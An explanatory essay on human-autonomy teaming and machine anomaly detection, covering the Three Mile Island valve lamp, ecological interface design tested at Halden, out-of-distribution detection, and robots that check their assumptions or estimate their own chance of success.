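### Whether "teammate" is the right word

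*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* says that people increasingly regard autonomous agents as team members rather than tools. On this view, a program counts as a team member if it communicates, makes its own decisions and does its share of interdependent work, all of which the software pilot did.

*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* takes a stricter view, arguing that teammates must not only be capable but also be able to predict and redirect one another, maintain common ground and adapt together. By this standard, the software pilot was at best a weak teammate, and the researchers who tested it concede that it had no concept of teamwork.

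Partners who believed a human pilot was software rated the pilot as a better team member, and were more eager to work with the same pilot again, than partners who knew the pilot was human. The ratings presumably reflected what people expected of software, so they do not settle how good a teammate the pilot was.

The word "team" can also describe an ordinary supervisory relationship. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes IMPACT, a US Air Force system that lets one operator direct several uncrewed vehicles by choosing "plays", as a coach does. Software agents work out the details, and the operator can change any play at any time. The operator needs to know what the agents will do, but the agents don't need a model of the operator, only instructions.

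"Teammate" is a reasonable description of the software pilot's place in the simulator, but it is misleading about what the software would report, because the software sent only the kinds of message its designers had provided for. A human colleague who sees something dangerous will usually mention it, even if that is not part of the job. Someone who thinks of a program as a colleague may expect the same and take silence to mean that all is well, as readers of medical images may do when a tool leaves an area unmarked.

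### Common ground with language models

The software pilot predates large language models, which can handle abbreviations and misspellings far better. A current model should do much better in the same role if the main problem was language, but its fluency would help less if the main problem was knowing what teammates need.

Research that Lindley and colleagues review suggests that fluent language models can still fail to establish common ground. Shaikh and colleagues (2024) had language models write turns in existing dialogues and counted grounding acts, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements, that people use to check that they understand each other. The models produced fewer of these than the human speakers and appeared to assume common ground instead of establishing it. These models are at least two years old, so the size of the gap may have changed. More recently, Dombi and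 colleagues (2025) and Poelitz and colleagues (2026) described models that cleared up an ambiguous phrase but missed a deeper disagreement about the task.

Giving the model more written background does not reliably solve the problem. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tested context files, which tell an agent about the project it is working on, and found that they made agents more expensive to run but not generally more successful. The experiment measured task success, not coordination with people, so it is only indirect evidence about shared understanding.

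People also contribute to the problem. Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that people seldom give language models feedback, and that the feedback they do give is often poor. In the simulator, the photographer at least told the pilot after each target whether the picture was good.

Software can also help people understand one another. Li and colleagues (2026) built XSynth, which uses generative AI to turn each person's view of a project into a diagram and combines the diagrams. Ten design teams that tried it reported a stronger shared mental model. This result is self-reported and concerns agreement among people rather than between people and the software.

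Between March and June 2026, Lindley and colleagues also interviewed and observed four members of a scientific team. The team used AI agents to help with large-scale biological data, and had moved from occasional use of AI to a fixed routine with a shared store of background documents, written specifications and structured rounds of questions. The routine made the team's use of agents more consistent and helped its members understand one another. The study had no comparison team, and the researchers present the case as an illustration rather than a test.

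They argue that a shared record can stay the same while its meaning for the work changes, so an agent may correctly follow a plan after the reason for it has gone. In the simulator, the navigator's altitude limit meant the same thing in every mission, so a template was enough to pass it on. In longer projects, an agent may also need to notice when an old instruction rests on an assumption that is no longer true.

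## Control-room displays built for unanticipated events

The software pilot could send only the kinds of message its designers had provided for. A machine can instead display the state of the equipment and leave people to work out what is wrong, as the pilots of Flight 32 did when they turned from the checklists to the system pages. This works only if the display shows the right thing, and one lamp at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did not.

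### The lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of one of the plant's reactors, and a relief valve correctly opened to release it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A lamp in the control room led the operators to believe that it had closed. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the lamp showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The lamp had been added after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

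Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Meanwhile, the operators thought the system was getting too full, because they judged it by the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. They cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core had no water for long periods and overheated. The commission found that the emergency supply would have prevented the damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had not reduced it.

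Other readings did not fit the idea that the system was too full. Pressure was falling, whereas adding water to a closed system normally raises it. The water had started to boil as the pressure dropped, and steam elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the pressuriser. The operators had readings of pressure and temperature, which together show whether water is boiling, but had no specific training in the dangers of boiling in the core. They also faced more than 100 alarms in the early stages, a flood like the one on Flight 32.

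Some people already knew about this hazard. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and closing a backup valve after about 20 minutes stopped the leak. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, both investigated. As with the corroding bolts on the Norwegian platform, the knowledge did not reach the people who needed it, because neither organization told other plants what operators should do.

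After the accident, the action plan described in the NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* called for every plant to show the position of these valves in its control room. This was an improvement, but it covered only the valves. If a pipe had cracked instead, the reactor could have lost the same water even though every valve lamp was correct.

### Ecological interface design

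Around 1990, Kim Vicente, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory proposed ecological interface design, a way of designing displays that would not need a separate lamp for every fault. Vicente and Rasmussen point out in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* that people cannot directly see the properties of a complex plant that matter for its goals. For example, nobody can look at a reactor and see how much heat is leaving it. Ecological interface design aims to show such properties on a screen. It is named after ecological psychology, the study of how people perceive their everyday surroundings.

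Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish three kinds of event. Operators handle familiar events from experience. Designers can provide an alarm and a procedure for unfamiliar events that they anticipated. When nobody anticipated an event, operators have to work out what is happening and invent a response.

These events call for different kinds of thinking, which Rasmussen had classified as skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based. *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor* (Lau and Jamieson, 2006) gives walking, following a procedure and solving a mathematical problem as respective examples. Knowledge-based thinking is generally the most demanding. According to *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), one goal of the method is a display that doesn't force people into harder thinking than the task requires but still supports all three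 kinds, since an operator may need any of them.

A conventional control room has roughly one indicator for each sensor. The operator reads a flow and a temperature separately and has to remember how they are related. An ecological display draws the relation, so the operator can see when it no longer holds.

### The abstraction hierarchy

To find out which relations to draw on the display, analysts describe the plant at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts, in what is called an abstraction hierarchy. Lau and Jamieson used one for the condenser of a nuclear plant, which cools steam from the turbine back into water.

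| Level | What it describes | In the condenser |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Condense steam efficiently, with as little pollution as possible |
| Abstract function | The physical laws it must obey | Conservation of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | The processes that take place | Pumping seawater, condensing steam, creating a vacuum, treating waste gases |
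| Physical function | The equipment and what it can do | The condenser, the cooling system and the gas-treatment systems |
| Physical form | What the equipment looks like and where it is | Left out |

Each level is the purpose of the level below it and the means of achieving the level above. For example, the cooling system exists to pump seawater, which carries away energy so that the steam condenses.

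If jellyfish clog the seawater intake, the condenser's pressure starts to rise, a sign that the plant is no longer condensing steam efficiently. At the level of physical laws, the operator sees that less heat is leaving with the seawater than is arriving with the steam. One level down, the flow of seawater is low, but at the level of equipment, the pumps are running normally. Even without a category for jellyfish, the operator can conclude that something must be obstructing the water.

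The analysis of the condenser alone took about three months of work by someone with no previous knowledge of nuclear plants, plus ten days from an expert on the plant. The physical laws took longest because they are hard for a newcomer to learn and check. The research teams divided the plant's steam-and-turbine side among themselves, and the condenser was one of its three parts.

But writing down the laws that govern a plant's components is a limited task, unlike listing hazards. A plant with 20 components, each either working or broken, has 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible combinations. An analyst who writes down those laws does not have to consider the combinations one by one. This is the method's main answer to the argument by Marron and colleagues that no list of hazards will ever be long enough.

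### Finding a leak in a tank

The simplest relation is the mass balance of a tank. Water flows in at 10 litres a minute and out at 8, and nothing else should enter or leave. The amount in the tank should therefore rise by

10 − 8 = 2 litres a minute.

Suppose it rises by only half a litre. The water unaccounted for is then

10 − 8 − 0.5 = 1.5 litres a minute,

so water is apparently leaving somewhere that no meter covers. The system needs no category called "leak" to show this, and it does not matter whether the cause is a cracked pipe, an open drain or a thief with a hose.

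A low-level alarm would not sound, because the tank is still filling. Automatic control would make the leak even harder to notice, because a controller that kept the level constant would let in 9.5 litres a minute to replace the 8 leaving through the pipe and the 1.5 leaking out. Bainbridge warned of this kind of masking. A display that compares inflow, outflow and level would still reveal the leak.

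A display can make the comparison by putting a bar for inflow above a bar for outflow and joining their ends with a line. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should be steady. The more the line slants, the faster the level should be changing. An operator who sees a slanting line beside a steady level can tell without arithmetic that something is wrong.

The display does not show which part of the relation is at fault. If the outflow meter reads 8 litres a minute when the true flow is 9.5, the same 1.5 litres a minute appear to go missing although the tank is sound. The operator needs other evidence, such as a second meter or a look at the floor. Measurement error can also mask small leaks. If each flow meter may be wrong by 2 percent, the difference between the flows may be wrong by 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 litres a minute, so the operator could not be confident about a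 smaller leak.

Choosing the right measurement is harder in a reactor. At Three Mile Island, the water level in the pressuriser was a poor guide to the total amount of water, because steam was pushing water into the pressuriser. A mass balance based on that level could have misled the operators further. A display comparing the water's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the water was boiling.

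### The Halden experiment

Most early tests of ecological displays took place in laboratories with simplified simulators, and researchers reported benefits in many of them. Jamieson tested an ecological display for a petrochemical plant with professional operators in a full-scope simulator, and the results agreed with much of the laboratory work. The few experiments on power generation used students and did not compare a complete ecological display with a conventional one.

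In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008), Lau, Jamieson and colleagues report a more realistic test at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. They used a full-scope simulator of a working Swedish plant with a boiling water reactor, in which the reactor itself makes the steam that drives the turbine. Six licensed crews from that plant took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the steam-and-turbine side, so the results are for the six turbine operators.

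They worked with three types of display:

- The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, with diagrams of pipes and valves and a number beside each sensor.
- The advanced displays kept those diagrams and added some graphics and small charts of recent changes.
- The ecological displays showed relations found with the abstraction hierarchy, such as mass and energy balances.

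The alarms were the same in all three conditions. Operators with the ecological displays could also call up traditional displays for parts of the plant that the ecological ones did not cover.

Each crew went through six scenarios. Three were procedure-guided, meaning the plant's written procedures could resolve the problem. The other three were knowledge-based, with unfamiliar faults that no procedure could resolve, and served as the experiment's unanticipated events. Each scenario began with five to ten minutes of monitoring before the first alarm and continued for another 30 to 40 minutes while the crew dealt with the problem. The researchers varied the order and pairing of displays and scenarios so that each crew used every display with both types of scenario.

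Before the experiment, experts on the plant wrote down what a good operator should notice and do in each scenario. During the experiment, an expert watched the operators and awarded up to three points for each item. The score for a period was the average across its items. The operators also rated how difficult each period had been, and the researchers used these ratings to adjust the scores for workload.

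They then tested whether the adjusted scores depended on the display, the type of scenario, the period, or a combination of these. In the table, F is the variation linked to each effect divided by the background variation, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if there were no effect.

| Effect | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Scenario type | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| Period | 0.14 | 0.72 |
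| Display and scenario type | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Display and period | 8.09 | below 0.01 |
| Scenario type and period | 1.95 | 0.22 |
| Display, scenario type and period | 6.08 | 0.02 |

No type of display was better overall. The effect of the display depended on both the type of scenario and the period, and this interaction accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores (last row). In the chart of average scores, the ecological displays had a clear advantage in the knowledge-based scenarios before the first alarm. The other differences between displays looked negligible.

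An advantage before the first alarm is useful because a conventional system gives the operator no message then, and no procedure would have helped in these scenarios.

Based on the theory, Lau and colleagues expected the ecological displays to help throughout the knowledge-based scenarios, including while operators were solving the problem. They suggest two reasons why the advantage did not last. Once an operator has decided what to do, much of the remaining work is carrying out the plan, which takes less problem-solving. The ecological displays also used the traditional controls, so operators acted on the plant the same way whichever display they had. Both are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

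### Situation awareness in the same crews

Operators can act correctly without understanding the situation, so the research team also measured their situation awareness. Burns, one of Lau's co-authors, led this analysis. The ecological displays improved situation awareness in scenarios the plant's designers had not provided for, where operators could not rely on procedures, but not in scenarios where procedures were available. The team concluded that ecological displays could help in unanticipated situations but that operators also need displays built around their routine tasks.

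Kwok (2007) was more cautious in a thesis from the same project, *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*. Using three measures of situation awareness, Kwok found that operators new to the ecological displays did about as well as operators with traditional ones, and expected the newcomers to do better with more training and experience.

The two conclusions may be compatible. If the displays help in one kind of scenario but make little difference in another, they can appear to make no difference overall. The choice of measure may also matter. The situation-awareness results come from the same six crews as the performance scores, so they are not independent confirmation.

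### How strong the evidence is

Six operators is a very small sample. Even if all six had scored higher with the ecological displays than with the traditional ones, this would happen by luck in one of every 64 experiments if the displays were equally good. Each operator also faced a different problem with each display. The researchers balanced the pairings across crews, but with six crews and three displays, only about two crews can have faced any given problem with the same display, so one unusually good operator could have affected the result.

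The exact claim is also in some doubt, because the statistics show only that the differences between displays varied with the scenario and the period. Lau and colleagues report no separate test of whether the ecological displays were better before the first alarm in knowledge-based scenarios, so that claim rests on a reading of the chart.

The adjustment for workload may also have removed some of the benefit that the experiment was meant to measure. One of the five questions on the workload form was about vague or ambiguous displays, and operators had reported less workload with the advanced and ecological displays than with the traditional ones. Lau and colleagues reasonably wanted to isolate problem-solving from the effort of coping with a busy scenario, but an unadjusted comparison alongside the adjusted one would have been informative.

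The expert who awarded the points watched the operators and could presumably see which display they were using. Writing the correct answers in advance limits how much a preference for one display could affect the scores. It is also a drawback in a test of how people handle the unexpected, because an operator who found a good solution the experts had not thought of might have received little credit.

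The events were unanticipated only by the operators, because experts had written them and somebody had to program the simulator to reproduce them. They are still a fair test of whether operators can find a fault that has no procedure, but not of how operators would handle an event that is new to everyone.

The operators also waited only five to ten minutes for something to go wrong, and must have suspected that something would. That is well within Bainbridge's limit for close attention, so the experiment does not show whether an operator would notice a broken balance hours into a quiet night shift.

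On the other hand, some conditions probably worked against the ecological displays. The operators had used the traditional layout for years at their own plant but had about seven hours of training for the experiment. They also had to combine two styles of display, although Lau and colleagues note that industrial control rooms often mix styles in the same way. Laboratory work has allowed more practice. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1994) describe a "(very) long-term study" in *Ecological interface design and operator competencies*.

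### What the display leaves out

An ecological display can only show relations between measured quantities. A crack that has not started to leak does not change the mass balance, so a display of that balance would not reveal it. On the Norwegian platform, a display of the flow through the valve would have looked normal until the bolts broke.

The analysts also have to include the right parts of the plant. Lau and Jamieson left two systems for treating radioactive waste gases out of the final condenser display, because the simulator did not reproduce some of the processes accurately enough. That made sense for an experiment, but in a real plant this display would not show a fault in either system, just as a list of alarms does not show a fault that was left off it.

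They omitted physical form because the location and appearance of equipment mean little in a simulator. In a real accident, location can connect the faults. On Flight 32, a display of energy and mass would have helped the pilots see what still worked, but they would have needed a map of the wiring to see why certain systems had failed together.

So designers still need some foresight. They have to know how the plant works and where to put the sensors, and they can be wrong about either. When equipment obeys well-understood laws, getting these right is much easier than foreseeing every fault. It is harder for a self-driving car, because conservation laws don't determine whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

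### Later tests and use in industry

Another small experiment, published in 2022 with funding from Harbin Engineering University in China, gave a similar result. Six operators used a traditional, an improved and an ecological display for a nuclear plant. In unexpected events, their situation awareness was significantly higher with the ecological display than with the other two. This makes it less likely that the Halden result was due to chance, but two experiments with six operators each are weak evidence for redesigning a control room.

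Designers have also applied the method in aviation, shipping, medicine and other fields. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed the applications since 1992 and found that they used the framework in different ways. A good result with one "ecological" display is therefore weak evidence for another, which may rest on a much less thorough analysis.

In 2008, Lau and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had yet to adopt the method widely, partly because realistic experiments were scarce. The industry is conservative and heavily regulated, and the best time to change a display is when a plant modernises its control room. Ecological displays showed no advantage when a procedure was available, so the strongest case is for adding them to the existing alarms and procedures, which were present in every condition tested at Halden.

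Operators may not be looking at the display when a relation breaks. In the tank example, a computer could calculate the missing 1.5 litres as easily as it could draw the bars, and alert the operator whenever the discrepancy was larger than meter error could explain. The alert would still not identify the fault, but the operator would learn that there was one without having to watch the screen.

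## Robots that report when their assumptions no longer hold

An alert about the missing 1.5 litres depends on a physical law. Software that interprets camera images of a street or a cluttered table needs some other standard of what is normal. Out-of-distribution detection uses the data the software learned from as that standard. Designers can also list the conditions the software needs to work and have the machine test them. Either method can produce an alarm about something the machine has no category for.

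### Scoring how unusual an input is

*Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on robot monitoring, defines a monitor as a formula that turns everything a robot has observed and done so far into a single score. The score rises as the data become less like those from successful runs. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold the designer has set. A good monitor raises an alarm early in a run that will fail, and rarely raises one in a run that would have succeeded. These aims conflict because a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but also more false ones.

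A simple score measures how far a value lies from the average:

score = |value − average| ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the usual values are. Suppose a car's software tells bicycles from cars by length alone (real software uses far more information). In its training data, cars average 4.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.4, and bicycles average 1.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. The software scores each new object against both classes, keeps the lower score, and raises an alarm if that score is above 3.

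A 5-metre estate car scores (5 − 4.5) ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 and does not set off the alarm. A 12-metre combine harvester scores (12 − 4.5) ÷ 0.4 = 18.75 and does, although the software has no category for farm machinery.

### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

It might seem simpler to use the classifier's own confidence and raise an alarm when it is low. That would fail with the harvester. Suppose training has produced this rule:

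confidence in "car" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × (length − 3)))

An object 3 metres long gets 50 percent, which is appropriate because that length is the dividing line between bicycles and cars. A typical car gets 95 percent. The harvester gets more than 99.9999 percent, so the software assigns its highest confidence to the object least like its training data. This happens because the rule only measures how far an object's length is beyond the dividing line, and nothing in the training data made the percentage level off for objects longer than any car.

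Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, almost always become highly confident when inputs are far enough from the training data. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into regions and applies a straight-line formula within each one. If an input keeps moving away from the training data in one direction, it eventually stays in a single region, where the gap between the classes' scores keeps growing and confidence approaches 100 percent.

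Camera images are a partial exception. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that confidence cannot rise without limit because a pixel has a maximum brightness. Confidence can still be very high. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence far from their training data, and found that this worked well without making them worse at their original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that outweighs the others far from the training data. Both methods are for inputs that look very different from the training data, and an image of an unfamiliar object on an ordinary road may not look different enough.

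### When out-of-distribution detection can be learned

A better detector cannot always solve the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) used a standard theory of machine learning to study whether an algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably get close to the best possible error rate. They found a necessary condition for this and proved that in some settings no algorithm can do it. They also found that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice, so detection can sometimes be learned.

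Such a detector is hard to build because its training data contain no examples of what it is supposed to find, which can be almost anything. The most obvious obstacle is that unfamiliar things can have the same measurements as familiar ones. A detector that measures only length, for example, cannot tell a 4.5-metre trailer from a car of the same length, however many cars it has learned from.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, noting that detection works reasonably well in practice. If the number of examples needed may vary from case to case, instead of one number having to be enough for every case, several of the previously impossible problems become learnable. This is a weaker guarantee for a safety engineer, who cannot tell beforehand how many examples will be enough for the hazard that turns up.

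### Most alarms about rare hazards are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose 1 camera frame in 10,000 contains a novel hazard. The detector catches 95 percent of these frames and gives false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary ones. In a million frames:

- 100 contain the hazard, and the detector raises an alarm on 95 of them.
- 999,900 are ordinary, and it raises an alarm on 49,995 of them.

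Of the 50,090 alarms, 95 are real, about 1 in 500. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could give a false alarm on only about 1 in 10,500 ordinary frames.

At ten frames a second, a 5 percent false-alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. The software could wait until five frames in a row look unusual. That would cut false alarms to about one in three million sets of five ordinary frames if errors on successive frames were independent, but a strange shadow that triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. Waiting also delays the alarm by almost half a second, and the detector may miss a hazard if it fails to flag just one of the five frames.

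The calculation also assumes that every unusual frame contains a hazard. The first snow of winter or a carnival float is new to the software but usually harmless. The paper *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* notes that an unplanned event can even make a robot's task easier. Familiar things can also be dangerous. Uber's test cars routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, so a detector of unusual scenes might well have failed to flag Elaine Herzberg. A useful alarm has to depend on whether a change affects what the machine is doing.

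### Checking a robot's assumptions

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called assumption-alignment tracking. Designers list the assumptions behind each of a robot's decision-making programs, then write small programs, called checkers, that test those assumptions while the robot works. The checkers detect a condition such as snow only if it breaks one of the listed assumptions.

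They tried the method on a simulated robot that has to reach its charger in a maze within a time limit. An overhead camera shows the whole maze. Three programs control the robot:

| Program | What it does | Some of its assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Turns the camera image into a map | The image is up to date and clear; nothing except the robot is blue; every obstacle is visible |
| Planner | Finds a path to the charger | The robot is the expected size; nothing else moves; a path exists |
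| Controller | Drives the wheels | The wheels respond; the robot moves straight and at the expected speed |

Some checkers also test the programs' results, for example whether the map stays consistent from one image to the next and whether the robot is getting closer to the charger. The researchers wrote no checker for the camera's position because it was too difficult to test.

At each moment, every checker reports whether its assumption holds. The software averages the latest answer with earlier ones, giving the latest 70 percent of the weight, to limit the effect of a single odd reading.

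A broken assumption does not necessarily mean that the robot will fail, so the software also has to estimate the effect. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, use this formula:

predicted total time = time so far + planned remaining time × delay factor

The software estimates the delay factor from past runs. It finds the moments when the checkers gave answers most similar to the current ones, looks up how much longer than planned the robot then took, and gives more weight to the closer matches. Suppose the robot has been moving for 60 seconds, its plan needs another 80, and the limit is 220. It will arrive in time if the delay factor is no more than 2, because 60 + 80 × 2 = 220. If moments with a delay factor of 2 or less carry 70 percent of the weight, the software predicts a 70 percent chance of success.

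### How well the checkers predicted failure

Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes. They varied the noise and distortion in the camera image, the speed of the wheels and how far the robot drifted to one side. The more broken assumptions the checkers detected, the longer the robot took. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.89 depending on the maze (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

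The software learned from two of the mazes and made predictions in the other two. It gave robots that later failed a much lower chance of success, both early in the run and before they had moved. Predictions based only on the robot's speed and progress took longer to become accurate. The result shows that the method works in new places, but the disturbances were of the same four types as in the training runs, so it doesn't show whether the method works with new kinds of fault.

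Cao and colleagues came closer to testing a new fault in one run, where they made the simulated robot drift more than twice as much as it ever had in training, so that it went in circles instead of straight. The checkers detected the broken assumptions, but the software had no similar examples to draw on and kept predicting success for a long time. The machine had completed two of the five steps from hazard to understanding, sensing and representation, but failed at judging the danger. An operator who saw only the predicted chance of success would have been falsely reassured, while the message "The robot is not moving straight" would have been correct.

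They also tested a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table within five minutes. For the first minute of one run, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The checker that should have detected movement on the table malfunctioned, and predictions based on the assumptions alone remained optimistic. But the robot also had progress checkers, which measured the number of moves completed and the time since the last one. With these, the software predicted failure after 30 to 40 seconds. Progress checkers need no information about the cause of a problem, so they can reveal problems that the other checkers miss, but they are of little use if the first sign of failure is a collision.

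The same robot also coped with a harmless surprise, a slight accidental change in the room's lighting. Several checkers reported broken assumptions, but the software still predicted success because the blocks remained visible and past runs had included similar changes. The robot finished in just under a minute. Relying on past runs prevented a false alarm in this case, but it led the software to dismiss a real problem with the drifting robot.

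In a follow-up, Cao (2023) added a second model that estimates whether the first model's prediction is right, partly from how far the situation is from the training data. This adds a form of out-of-distribution detection, which could help with a case like the drifting robot. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2024) turn the self-assessments into explanations for people. These should be more useful than a percentage alone, because an operator who knows which assumption has failed knows what to check.

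### The list of assumptions is also written in advance

Designers who cannot foresee every hazard may not be able to list every assumption either. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2024) write that the number of assumptions behind a sophisticated robot "can be staggeringly large", and that it is difficult to identify and check them all. Cao and colleagues accept that doing so may be infeasible. Self-assessment also takes considerable work. The maze robot needed more than 2,700 lines of code for it, compared with about 1,100 for its behaviour.

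The best reply is that one assumption can cover many causes, as with the boiler's flue. "The robot moves straight" fails if a motor wears out, a tyre goes flat, a cable wraps round an axle or the floor is icy, and the designer need not foresee any of these. A check on whether Uber's "other" objects stayed still would have worked for a deer or a runaway shopping trolley as well as for Herzberg. Comparing the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors would have revealed a fault whatever its cause.

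Cao and colleagues also found that one fault often breaks several assumptions. For example, noise in the camera image made the robot appear to be moving incorrectly. Checkers for the sensors alone predicted failure well and needed much less code than the full set. The system can therefore still be useful if its designer misses some assumptions, at least in a maze where half the disturbances were in the camera.

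A robot can still be slow to predict failure when none of its checkers tests for the problem. In another of their simulations, a robot crossed a grid and the researchers added walls after 15 moves. A checker detected the change at once, but the robot was still getting closer to its goal, so the predicted chance of success soon recovered. From move 29 the robot hit walls frequently. None of the assumption checkers tested for this, and predictions based on them did not respond until move 36. The robot had a collision sensor all along, and a progress checker that counted collisions responded much sooner.

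The reply is therefore convincing for assumptions that designers can state and the machine can measure. It does not help with assumptions that designers don't realise they are making, or with those the machine cannot test, such as the one about the position of the maze robot's camera.

### Robots that estimate their own chance of success

In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) propose a complementary method in which the robot evaluates its own model of the task, without a separate list of assumptions. They call the result machine self-confidence, which they define as a robot's trust in its own ability to do what people have asked of it. The robot assesses five factors: whether it has interpreted the task correctly, whether its model matches the world, whether its planning method is good enough, whether the plan is likely to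 produce an acceptable result, and how it has done on similar tasks.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether such estimates help people make decisions. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid. Craters ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course while it drove itself. Participants could let the robot drive itself, steer it themselves or abort.

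Before each task, the robot simulated the journey 100 times. It scored 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost one for each move. The software weighed the good results against the bad ones and expressed the robot's confidence on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw these reports, while others saw randomly chosen ones. All participants also did some tasks without reports.

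Participants had significantly fewer failures with the real reports than with none. They also aborted more often, which was sometimes the right decision. A success earned up to five points towards their bonus, an abort two and a failure none. If the small deduction for steering by hand is ignored, aborting earned more points on average when the chance of success was below 40 percent. Trust in the robot rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

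People also divided the work more sensibly, steering more when the robot reported low confidence. But they tended to follow even inaccurate reports, so a robot that estimated its own ability poorly could make its operator's decisions worse.

The simulations used the actual positions of the craters and debris, so the experiment did not include a hazard that was missing from the robot's model. If the model had left out a crater, the robot might have reported "very good" confidence, and participants would probably have believed it. Some of the robots moved at random half the time, a fault that the simulations apparently ignored. Conlon and colleagues do not report separately how much the real reports helped people with those robots.

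A report made before a task starts can also go out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a robot that keeps comparing what it observes with what its model predicted. It calculates a surprise index, which is the probability of an observation less likely than the one it has just made. For example, the model might predict that the robot will have travelled 10 metres, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the robot has travelled only 8.5 metres, it is three standard deviations short and the index is about 0.003. When the index falls below a threshold, the robot repeats its simulations and sends the operator a new report.

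The index can react to anything that slows the robot down, such as mud or a failing battery. But the new estimate comes from the same kind of model as the old one. If the model doesn't represent mud, the robot may simulate the rest of the journey at full speed and report that it expects to succeed. The robot should therefore tell the operator that it has moved more slowly than predicted, as well as giving the new estimate.

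The paper criticises assumption checking for showing only the robot's present condition and not predicting whether a problem will affect the outcome. This is a little unfair to Gautam and colleagues, because their method does predict the chance of success. However, the drifting robot shows that the prediction can be badly wrong.

Operators could also ask a robot how likely it is to succeed, although people seldom ask about a danger they do not suspect. *Can you do this?* (2020) describes a small humanoid robot that answers questions about its chance of success before, during and after a task.

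### Language models that judge whether an odd scene matters

A surprise index does not show whether a surprise is dangerous. General knowledge helps in judging that. For example, a mattress matters to a driver if it is lying in the road, but usually not if it is tied to a roof rack. Language models have learned a lot of this knowledge from text, so researchers have begun to use them to judge unusual scenes.

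*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the term "semantic anomalies" for cases where a machine's high-level reasoning fails, rather than its perception or control. For example, a self-driving car might correctly recognise a traffic light but not detect that the light is lying on the back of a lorry. Traffic lights and lorries are both familiar, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar objects would find nothing wrong.

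Language models can be slow. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a robot that turns a camera image into a caption and has a language model classify any anomaly. Over 88 measurements, this took between 6 and 51 seconds, averaging 20. When the delay was long, the answer typically came after the robot had acted. In Tempe, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so even the fastest of these answers would have come too late. The robot used a cheap, low-powered computer, and better hardware would presumably be faster.

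In a survey, 73 percent of the robot's users said that its anomaly detection helped them feel safer. That does not show that they were safer, and a false sense of security could make them less watchful.

Designers can avoid some of the delay by dividing the work. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a fast detector flags anything unusual, and a slower language model then determines how to respond. The detector can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces so that similar scenes or descriptions get similar numbers. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* reports that an earlier detector of this type outperformed GPT-4 at detecting failures. The drawback is that the language model never processes a scene that the detector classifies as normal.

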